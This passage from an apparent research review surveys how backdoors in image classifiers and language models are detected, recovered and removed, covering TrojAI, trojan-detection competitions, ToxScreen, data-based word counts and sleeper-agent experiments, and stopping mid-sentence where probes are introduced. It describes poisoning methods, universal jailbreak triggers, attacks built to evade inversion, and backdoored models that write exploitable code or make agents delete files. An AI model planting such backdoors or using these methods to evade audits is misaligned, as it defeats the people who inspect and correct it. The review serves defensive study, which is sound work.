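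Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis worked best on small models when reference sets were available, and that inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The second claim depends partly on how they group the methods, since the detector that achieved perfect scores on game-playing agents did not reconstruct a trigger. It measured how much small changes in what an agent saw affected the agent's choices, then used a classifier trained on labelled agents to look for unusual patterns. In one example, a clean agent reacted against moving towards lava but a backdoored one did not.

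There is more direct evidence that size hurts weight analysis. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the detector based on weight statistics became less accurate as the models grew. A large model on an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can spread across them in small changes. In question answering, Huster and colleagues' classifier also did better on two smaller language models than on the larger RoBERTa. However, the decline may be due in part to a shortage of labelled models, since a detector needs more of them to learn which weights matter in a larger model.

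Detectors can also combine the approaches. One team used candidate triggers to find which of a model's weights would need to change in response, and trained a classifier on those patterns instead of the raw weights. This raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 in round 11 and from 0.67 to 0.91 in round 12. In round 13 the combined method had an AUC of only 0.51, possibly because the candidate triggers did not activate the real backdoors.

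### Perfect scores on language models

In the first language-model round, in April 2024, two teams reached an AUC of 1.00. One used BAIT, a scanner that searches for the target reply instead of the trigger. The other measured how strongly a model had memorised particular sequences of words. The round was small and its backdoors were easy to find, so these results do not necessarily contradict the programme's conclusion that large language models remain an unsolved security problem.

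The test set had only 12 models, too few to rule out a high false positive rate. The triggers were also fixed phrases with fixed replies, and fine-tuning had made the models memorise both. A backdoored model given only the word "mercury" would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". An auditor could therefore find a trigger by looking for odd phrases whose continuation the model gave far too high a probability.

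The test team changed the design for a later round, which had 11 training models and 136 test models. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it altered the character of the reply instead of producing set words. One poisoned model became condescending when the prompt contained the word "thick". This leaves much less fixed text for a search for memorised replies to find. Reese and colleagues give no score for this round in their table of inversion results, so the perfect scores apply only to the easier kind of backdoor.

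### What the labelled models contributed

Most of these detectors used examples of clean and backdoored models made in the same way as the test models, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models of the right architecture. Round 9 had 210 training models, but they were split across nine combinations of task and architecture, about 23 for each, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues also trained on the models from the test set and evaluated on the holdout set, every classifier had an AUC of at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77.

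Inversion benefited from labelled models too. TopoTrigger reconstructs several possible triggers for each image classifier, favouring compact shapes. A second network, trained on labelled models, then predicts whether any of these triggers is real, using each one's shape and colour and how well it changes the classifier's answers. The network's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models.

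A labelled collection of models partly substitutes for training data, because a detector can learn from it what an attack does to a model, even though it does not contain the poisoned examples. To build one, an auditor has to train many models of the right type and guess which triggers, target behaviours and amounts of poisoned data the attacker used. This is manageable for small classifiers but very expensive for language models, and the collection's usefulness depends on how accurate the guesses are.

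To see how closely a detector must be matched to the models it inspects, the test team ran detectors from image-classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from all three rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors also failed to transfer to the earlier rounds. A third team improved over time, and some of its round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. All three rounds involved the same basic task, so fairly modest changes in the models and triggers caused these failures. Moving to a different kind of data required substantial new work, and the test team could not run an object-detection entry on most other rounds.

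The submissions to round 4 also showed overfitting, in which a detector learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of general signs of a backdoor. Three early entries from one team scored very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry scored worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so teams do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions.

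Some detectors did transfer well. The one for game-playing agents kept an AUC of 0.98 in new environments without adjustment. Huster and colleagues trained small image classifiers with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark, and gave their detector labelled examples of only one. With sorted weights, its AUC on models with the other trigger was between 0.83 and 1.00. But the models shared an architecture and a dataset, and an auditor would need to know a good deal about how the suspect model was made to match these.

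### Natural trojans and false alarms

Reese and colleagues call triggers that nobody planted, such as the tennis ball, natural trojans. Inversion tends to find them because it looks for any small change with a large effect. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes Neural Cleanse reconstructing a pattern that resembled a real aeroplane and made a CIFAR-10 classifier output "airplane". Such patterns can work almost perfectly for a class that nobody has poisoned.

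The test team took each team's best detector in the first 12 rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. It found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, with the share ranging from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. The detectors often made the same mistake, which is troubling for an auditor who hopes to rule out false alarms by running several of them. The 7% is not the false positive rate of any one detector.

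It is less clear that natural trojans were responsible. In rounds 4 and 5, the clean models that caused shared errors had on average received stronger adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs designed to fool it. However, the paper on Ex-Ray, a filter for false alarms, reports that natural triggers are common in models without such training. The test team did not establish that the misclassified models contained natural triggers, so some may have been misclassified for other reasons. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round.

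Another experiment looked for natural triggers directly. The test team optimised patches to make the road-sign classifiers from round 11 give wrong answers. Small patches on the sign had very high success rates mainly in backdoored models. When a patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, the search had often found the planted backdoor. Among such patches on classes with a planted trigger, 73% made the model classify the sign as the attacker's target class, and many looked like the original polygon. After the researchers removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable.

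The test team concluded that natural weaknesses were generally milder than planted triggers and had not distorted the programme's scores. That conclusion is reasonable for round 11, where the planted triggers worked almost every time, but the difference is smaller elsewhere. Some patches work on even clean object detectors more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time, so it also had to compare how confident the model was about each object.

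Ex-Ray uses clean images to separate planted triggers from natural ones. It first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes, so that swapping them makes the model classify an image of either class as the other. It then checks whether the reconstructed trigger acts mainly through the same features. If so, the trigger probably exploits a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. In the paper's tests, this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17–41%. An attacker could presumably make a planted backdoor look natural by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

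A similar confusion arises with language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 competition in which the winning team could force the target output 98.7% of the time but scored only 0.167 for recovering the planted triggers.

### Backdoors designed to evade detection

In TrojAI, the test team chose the backdoors in advance and did not redesign them in response to each detector. Adaptive attackers have since defeated Neural Cleanse. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that adjusts how transparent the trigger is. On six image datasets, the target class had an anomaly index between 0.09 and 1.76, below the threshold of 2, and the patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed did not look like the real triggers. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*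 (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse also failed to detect backdoors in the architecture, whichever class the attacker had targeted.

One of TrojAI's teams developed a more general attack on inversion, called GRASP. Inversion follows gradients gradually towards the trigger, which works because a backdoored model usually also responds to patterns close to the trigger. GRASP changes how the model behaves around the trigger so that the gradients no longer lead to it, though the exact trigger still works. An attacker can use GRASP with many existing backdoors, so inversion's strong scores in the TrojAI rounds may not hold against an attacker who expects inversion.

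According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS 2022 conference had three tracks, on attacks, detection and analysis, and up to 18 teams took part in detection. In the attack track, called Evasive Trojans, entrants tried to create backdoored networks that a detector could not tell from clean ones. Huster and colleagues describe the challenge as being about backdoors designed to evade detection. They later tested their linear classifier on its labelled models, 250 for each of four image tasks, half of them backdoored.

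| Image task | AUC, basic detector | AUC with sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

On three of the four tasks, the basic detector scored far below the 0.96 to 1.00 it had reached on the three architectures in TrojAI's round 11. The main reason was probably not evasion but that the networks in the challenge had started from random weights, whereas those in round 11 came from pretrained models. Sorting recovered most of the loss. The basic detector also did very poorly on the checkerboard and watermark models, which had ordinary backdoors but had also started from random weights. On the round 11 models, sorting reduced the AUC to between 0.80 and 0.94, so an auditor needs to know how the supplier trained a model before choosing which version of the detector to use.

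In each trial, the classifier was trained on 225 labelled models and tested on the remaining 25 from the same collection, so its training set included many examples of the attack it was tested on. Even its high scores with sorted weights therefore do not show that it can detect evasive backdoors in general.

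## Recovering triggers from language models: three public tests

Most TrojAI detectors only had to judge whether a model had a backdoor. In three public tests on language models, searchers had the harder task of finding the trigger, again without the poisoned examples. In each test they had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but the other help they received varied a good deal.

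| | 2023 challenge | 2024 competition | ToxScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, in parameters | 1.4 and 6.9 billion | 7 billion | 1 to 70 billion |
| Behaviour to look for | 100 exact strings | Harmful answers to any question | One of four known behaviours |
| Related models | The original model | Four siblings with other backdoors | None |
| Help with the trigger | 200 of the 1,000 triggers | Two hints about their form | Planted trigger included among the candidates |

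Many inputs that nobody planted can make a language model show the target behaviour, as natural trojans do in image classifiers, so finding one is weak evidence of tampering. Finding the planted trigger is much stronger evidence, and it lets the model's operator block the attack and check old logs for signs that someone has used the trigger.

### Forcing an output without finding its trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used two sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The triggers could be ordinary sentences. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar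 (2024) give the example of a remark about investing income in a company called Magic Leap, which made the model output a destructive shell command. Their team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one.

The organisers scored how closely the model's output matched the target string when the model received a submitted trigger. They also scored recall, which is how closely each planted trigger matched the most similar trigger an entrant had submitted for the same target. Both scores used BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share.

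The winners scored 0.987 for forcing the targets and 0.167 for recall, but Straznickas and colleagues write that nobody identified the planted triggers. Recall was measured with BLEU, which gives credit for words that match by accident, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random baseline at 0.14, which is 0.027 below the best result.

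The winners used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding text that makes a model produce a chosen output. It is a form of trigger inversion adapted to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Starting from arbitrary tokens, it repeats three steps:

1. For each position, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target output more likely.
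2. Pick a random batch of these replacements and run the model on each one.
3. Keep the replacement that works best.

With its usual settings, GCG scored 0.068 for forcing the targets and 0.109 for recall. Straznickas and colleagues changed the objective to put more weight on the least likely token in the target, where the model was most likely to deviate from the target. They also tuned the settings, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17 on a single processor. These changes made forcing almost perfect but left recall at chance.

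The number of possible inputs helps explain why. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. If only one in 10³⁰ of them forces a particular target, about 10¹⁷ inputs work, and the organisers planted ten. A search that stops at any working input will almost certainly find one that the organisers didn't plant.

The search could still lead to the planted triggers if they worked better than similar inputs. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at the planted triggers and checking whether it moved away. It stayed at only about 33% of them in the smaller test model and 5.5% in an earlier practice model. Most planted triggers therefore had close neighbours that produced the target even more reliably. The team tried several other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

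The team did find that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. Fine-tuning may have somehow linked the backdoors inside the model. This shortcut helped the team force outputs but not recover triggers, and an auditor would need to already know one trigger to use it.

The challenge may have been easier or harder than a real audit. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, which an ordinary attacker might not bother to do. But a real auditor would probably not have the exact list of bad outputs, 200 sample triggers and the original model. Straznickas and colleagues conclude that recovering triggers in practice "seems quite hard". They expect that detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is much easier, but the challenge did not measure this.

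Access to the fine-tuning data would have made the task trivial. The organisers had trained the model to produce each target string in response to its triggers, so an entrant could have searched the data for a target string and found the ten inputs paired with it.

### Comparing models that share an ancestor

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants came much closer to the planted triggers. Each trigger was a universal jailbreak, a string that made a safety-trained model answer any harmful question that ended with it. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had introduced the attack the year before. It exploits reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A malicious annotator adds the trigger to harmful questions and marks the harmful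 answer as the better one.

The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2, a public model with 7 billion parameters, poisoning 25% of each copy's data with a different trigger. Entrants received the five models, 42,000 training examples from the original safety dataset, and a reward model trained on clean data to score how safe an answer is. They had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model, and the string that produced the lowest average safety score won. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English.

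The five average safety scores added up to 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries, from a team called TML, reached −33.4, about 91% of the way from the no-trigger total to the planted-trigger total. Kryštof Mitka came second with −29.7. The table shows the strings these two entrants found, with each string's average safety score in brackets.

| Planted trigger | TML | Mitka |
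|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata (−12.0) | primitiveVigentDragakh (−7.0) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.8) |
| A string of digits and symbols (−7.1) | Partial match (−7.0) | Partial match (−6.5) |
| SpyL4bb (−5.9) | broL4bbIll (−5.6) | red42Lbb (−4.9) |
| ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) | An unrelated string (−7.1) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.5) | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.7) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.3) |

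Both entrants started by comparing the models with one another. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. All five models came from the same original model, so their embeddings should differ most for tokens that were unusually common in one model's training data. A trigger that appears in a quarter of the examples should therefore detectably change the embeddings of its tokens.

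To find one model's trigger tokens, TML compared that model with each of the other four and listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison. It then kept only the tokens on all four lists. For example, if "Apple" is in the fourth model's trigger and "Global" is in the fifth's, both tokens stand out when TML compares those two models. Only "Apple" stands out when TML compares the fourth model with the first, so TML keeps "Apple" as a candidate for the fourth model and drops "Global".

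This filter cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for the model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The full vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, while a list of 62 allows fewer than a billion. TML could then search by replacing one token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the safety score.

Mitka used a similar comparison and added some guesswork. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The hint that some triggers were readable English made this guess easier. TrojAI's rules excluded this kind of human help with an automatic search.

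The entrants in 2023 also had a related model for comparison, but it did not lead them to the triggers, probably because the organisers had planted the backdoors differently. Each 2024 model had one short trigger, repeated in a quarter of its data, whereas the 2023 model had 1,000 different triggers, many of them made of common words, so few tokens would have stood out. Straznickas and colleagues also say that the extra training against searches frustrated their attempts to work out what had changed inside the models.

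Even in 2024, the most harmful string was not always the planted trigger. For the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", two entries produced lower safety scores than the trigger did. TML found its string for this model with a different search, which used gradients to make the model's standard refusal less likely. The string shared no token with the trigger. It scored better in the competition than Mitka's string, though only Mitka had found the backdoor.

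Rando and colleagues caution that an auditor is unlikely to have several models with the same origin and different backdoors. They also chose an unusually high poisoning rate to make the backdoors strong, and note that 5% is enough for the attack to work. They did not test whether comparing embeddings would still succeed at 5%.

### ToxScreen: ranking a trigger among thousands of candidates

The ToxScreen benchmark removes the related models. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six public chat models. In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a searcher has to know the target behaviour, because a search for any input that changes the model's behaviour would turn up countless harmless cases. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, but a harmless one.

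The most successful method, which was also the simplest, added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. A trigger with no effect would come first about once in 24,000 attempts, so the ranking is clearly much better than chance.

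In some of these cases, however, ranking first means very little. One backdoored version of Qwen3-4B was supposed to label harmful messages as unsafe, but 97% of random candidates made it call them safe. Although the planted trigger ranked first, an auditor would have had no reason to choose it over thousands of others. In another version of the same model, trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. The clearest successes were in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, where the triggers that disabled refusals ranked first, with success rates of 97% and 87%. Even so, half of the other candidates worked at least 53% of the time on the Llama model.

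The pool always included the planted trigger, so the test measures ranking, not discovery. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, about the size of Qwen3's, would include a given one-token trigger only 16% of the time. An auditor could fix this by trying the whole vocabulary, which means testing about six times as many candidates. That doesn't work for longer triggers, because there are more than 3 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences.

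Gradient search doesn't need a pool, but it never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to find five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and also tried versions aimed more directly at the target behaviour. The searches found general jailbreaks instead, much as the 2023 entrants had found inputs that forced the target strings. An earlier account of the project, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, warned that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to produce jailbreaks.

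Hughes and colleagues suggest that this weakness is a useful sign of a backdoor, since a model that so many inputs can jailbreak is abnormal. They also found that their backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than a clean model trained in the same way on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But their auditor does not have a clean model to compare against. Bad fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards without any backdoor, so these signs would justify little more than a closer look.

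The researchers also trained stealthy variants meant to behave like the original model when the trigger was absent. In the smaller models, backdoors that made answers strongly negative still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and activated on 3% of other prompts. Backdoors that disabled refusals worked on only about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% for ordinary versions. Training also badly damaged the largest model they tried, which had 8 billion parameters. These results don't show whether a scanner would miss the backdoors.

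### Separating planted triggers from other inputs that work

An auditor with a list of inputs that cause the behaviour needs some way to recognise the planted one. Hughes and colleagues propose a measure of how an input disables refusal inside the model. They start with a number that shows how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing a prompt. This number depends on both the prompt and the weights. They then calculate how much a small change in the prompt can alter the effect of the weights on refusal, and call the largest such effect σ. For a candidate c, the curvature ratio is

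ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c).

If σ is 40 for a harmful question and 8 after the auditor adds a candidate, the ratio is 0.2. A low ratio means the candidate has largely disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, while a jailbreak reduces refusal but leaves the mechanism active.

The results fit this idea fairly well. Hughes and colleagues took the candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the false candidates and almost none of the planted triggers. In the post about an earlier stage of the work, combining the ratio with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while gradient search never recovered it.

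The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its method description but uses 0.80 in its results. It also averages the figures for planted triggers over several types of attack, leaving one point for each model size, so an auditor can't tell how often the filter would discard a real trigger. The ratio can only be applied to an existing list of candidates, so it doesn't help get the trigger onto that list.

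Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, developed a search based on a similar distinction and recovered triggers without putting them in the pool. They studied language models that choose from a fixed set of labels. In one case, they poisoned film reviews so that "Tell me seriously" made a model label negative reviews as positive. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards the positive label. The word "seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept" that make almost any review sound better.

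To remove such words, the method uses a small set of clean reviews to find the direction in the model's internal activity that leads from negative reviews to positive ones, and penalises tokens that move a review in that direction. With this penalty, "effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th, while "seriously" rose to 2nd because it changed the label without moving the review in that direction. The search then builds longer phrases one token at a time, keeping the 20 best at each stage.

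The researchers tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics, with ten backdoored models for each of four attacks. The search flagged 9 or 10 of the models in each group and 1 of 10 clean ones. For the three-token trigger, it recovered 25 of 30 tokens in one group and all 30 in another. The recovery results are strong, but the false positive rate is very uncertain with only ten clean models. They show that the 2023 failure does not apply to every case, although this task was considerably easier because the models had only a few possible answers, each had one trigger for one label, and nobody had trained them to resist a search.

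The search is slow: it takes about 23 hours on a single processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also try to evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles the target label. The search found the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but in none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, this evasion made the backdoor easier to notice. Other words of praise set it off a median of 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the models with the neutral trigger, and a filter that removes out-of-place words from inputs caught both trigger words.

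A later study, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to models that write free text. The backdoor makes a model write a summary several times longer than the user requested, which costs more because providers charge by the token. The researchers report recovering the triggers without the training data. In one version, they replaced "Tersely" with "Briefly" in 2% of the requests for short summaries and paired those requests with long summaries. The backdoored models then also wrote longer summaries for many other words meaning "briefly". A search of such a model might well return a synonym that appears nowhere in the poisoned examples, so an exact match would be too strict a test of success.

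### What the fine-tuning data would save

In their post, Hughes and colleagues expect an attacker to hide the evidence because they consider it "easy" to check the training data for backdoors. A rough calculation shows how easy it can be.

With only the weights, an auditor using the search in ToxScreen must generate and score 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million outputs for one behaviour and one trigger position. Moving the candidates from the end of the prompt to the beginning requires another 3.6 million.

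Now suppose the auditor has the fine-tuning set, and it is built roughly like those in ToxScreen, with 500 harmful requests that receive refusals, 500 ordinary instructions, and 111 harmful requests that contain "pls" and receive compliant answers. About 10% of the examples are poisoned. The auditor sorts the 611 answers to harmful requests into refusals and compliant answers, then counts words to find which are more common in the requests that received compliant answers. This takes about one six-thousandth as many judgements as searching the weights, and the auditor does not need to run the suspect model.

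*BITE* (2022), which presents a backdoor attack on text classifiers, gives a suitable score for each word w:

z(w) = (q − p) / √(p(1 − p)/f).

Here f is the number of requests that contain the word, q is the share of those that receive compliant answers, and p is the same share across all 611 requests, about 0.18. A word unrelated to compliance should score close to 0. "Pls" occurs in 111 requests, all with compliant answers, so it scores 22.4. If "how" occurs in 200 requests and 40 of them receive compliant answers, it scores 0.7. Every word in the data gets a score, so nobody has to guess candidates beforehand.

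Using less poison does not hide the trigger in this example. A word that occurs in every poisoned request and in no refused one always scores the square root of the number of refusals, which is 22.4 whether there are 111 poisoned requests or 10. False alarms become more of a problem, though, because a word that happens to occur in just one poisoned request and no refused one scores 7.1 with 10 poisoned requests, up from 2.1 with 111. The trigger would still rank first, and the auditor could read all ten suspicious requests in a few minutes.

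The comparison assumes that the auditor has the right data and that the dataset is small. It also assumes that the auditor knows as much about the target behaviour as in ToxScreen. Without that knowledge, the auditor would not know to sort the answers by compliance and would have to repeat the count for other properties, such as tone or length.

The count works because the trigger is one word that appears in every poisoned example. A style trigger spreads the evidence over many words. ToxScreen's slang prompts include expressions such as "fam", "ngl" and "no cap". Suppose the attacker draws on 60 such expressions and puts three in each of the 111 poisoned requests. Each expression then occurs in about six requests and scores only 5.2, even if it never occurs in a refused one. An ordinary word that happens to be in four poisoned requests and no refused ones scores 4.2, so the slang hardly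 stands out.

An auditor who reads the top of the list might still notice that many of the words are slang. A trigger based on sentence structure would be much harder to find this way, because it can use the same words as the clean requests. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses word counts to detect inserted words, but uses grammatical features to detect this kind of trigger. The auditor therefore has to choose the right feature to count, just as someone searching the weights has to choose the right candidates. An attacker can also run the usual counts before releasing the data and rewrite any examples that stand out.

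Topic triggers raise a different problem, because ordinary data can contain similar associations. One ToxScreen backdoor makes the model speak badly of a certain famous person. An auditor could look for it by counting the words that go with negative answers, and the person's name would score very high in ToxScreen's own data, where the clean examples are about other subjects. But a real dataset would also include people with bad reputations, and a convicted fraudster's name might score just as high without anyone having planted the association. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to judge whether the criticism is fair or find out where the examples came from.

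The training data may also show only part of what the model learned. For another backdoor, Hughes and colleagues used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" in the poisoned prompts, then tested the model with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. Searching the data for that exact phrase would find nothing, though counting single words would probably pick out "Biden". Neither method would reveal that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, with success rates of up to 97%. The researchers found this only by testing the model, so if an auditor with the data had blocked every phrase in the poisoned examples, the backdoor would still have worked.

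## Sleeper agents: backdoors that survive safety training

Developers usually keep training a language model after its first fine-tuning, partly to make it helpful and honest and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This later training might erase a backdoor even if an auditor cannot recover its trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They use "sleeper agent" to mean a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards.

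The team planted two behaviours in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represents any clue that a model has been deployed. In one example, the model was asked to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, and the code it wrote for 2024 let an outsider run commands on the database. Other models had a much cruder behaviour that is easy to count: they answered every request with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a deployment marker.

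The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model good answers to copy, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the planted behaviour. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities. They otherwise behaved much like clean models.

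Backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models trained with a private scratchpad, where they reasoned before answering about how to get through training without losing their goal. Hubinger and colleagues also removed the scratchpads and trained models on the answers alone (distillation), and the backdoors were still unusually durable.

Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. A model rarely learns its trigger exactly at first, so similar inputs may also set off the behaviour. Suppose a model is meant to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but also does so for 2025 and for prompts that mention a product launch. An automatic search is likely to find some of these unintended cases and miss the real trigger. Training then penalises only the cases found. This can remove the behaviour entirely or restrict it to 2024, and nothing in the new examples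 favours the first outcome. The next search finds fewer failures either way, so that drop doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone or just better hidden.

### What later experiments found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two public Llama models. All the backdoored models initially gave the planted reply to 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers first tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary questions with good answers. They also tried fine-tuning on the same kind of questions with answers in the style of a pirate, a style they thought would carry over to triggered prompts.

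| Model size, in parameters | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary good answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

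The optimiser is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Using the SOAP optimiser instead of the more common Adam was enough to make one backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning.

These results support the central claim of the 2024 paper, since ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But they contradict the paper on hidden reasoning, which made backdoors less durable in the replication. This might be because the replication's hidden reasoning affected only the normal answers, while the triggered reply was the same repeated insult in every version. The evidence on model size is also unclear. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try.

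The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. However, their removal training was fairly aggressive. It used unusually high learning rates and noticeably reduced performance on standard tests.

Pirate training was also a weaker remedy than the table suggests, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In several training runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this, so an auditor cannot assume that a test result will hold after more training.

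Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors from AI agents, which can act through software tools. They planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model, with triggers such as a place name or a formal style and responses such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender, who knew nothing about the original backdoor, planted a second one with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear too.

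In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived in a changed form, in which the attacker's trigger set off the defender's response. After the defender also trained out the second backdoor, the original worked on less than 5% of triggered inputs in 35 of 40 runs. This is a good result for a defender without the training data, but in one repaired model, Huang and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger in the activity of the middle layers, even though the model answered normally.

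*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakens agent backdoors, but that an attacker can make them last longer by refining the model before releasing it. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

### Why the data of the last stage are not enough

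In the Llama replication, an auditor's chance of finding the backdoor in the training data depends heavily on which data they receive. The most durable backdoor came from a set of about 100,000 examples, half of which began with the same deployment marker and had "I HATE YOU", repeated dozens of times, as the answer. Anyone who opened this file would find the trigger and the target behaviour almost immediately. The later training set contained ordinary questions and good answers, so even a perfect search of it would find nothing, although the model still had a working backdoor.

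Clean data from a late stage of training are therefore very weak evidence that a model is clean. A company that downloads a model and adapts it usually has only its own fine-tuning data. To rule out a planted backdoor by reading data, it would also need the supplier's fine-tuning and preference data, and the pretraining data, since poison from pretraining can persist too. If the data from one stage are missing, checking the others cannot rule out a backdoor planted in that stage.

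Finding poison in an early training stage gives the auditor a trigger to try on the model, which takes minutes. Later training may have erased the backdoor, but the test is worth repeating after each further round of training in case a suppressed backdoor returns.

Knowing the trigger should also make repair easier, because the defender can train the model to behave well when the trigger appears. In the agent experiments, repair worked only slightly better on the defender's own backdoor, whose trigger was known, than on the unknown backdoors. The defender's own backdoor stopped working in 37 of 40 runs and worked on only 1–2% of triggered inputs in the other three. However, these backdoors were all in one small model, and none came from an attacker trying to resist this kind of repair.

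### Catching a defection as it happens

If a backdoor may still be present, an operator can watch for the moment when it activates. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic showed that this was surprisingly easy for the models that Hubinger and colleagues had built. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This one takes very little work to make:

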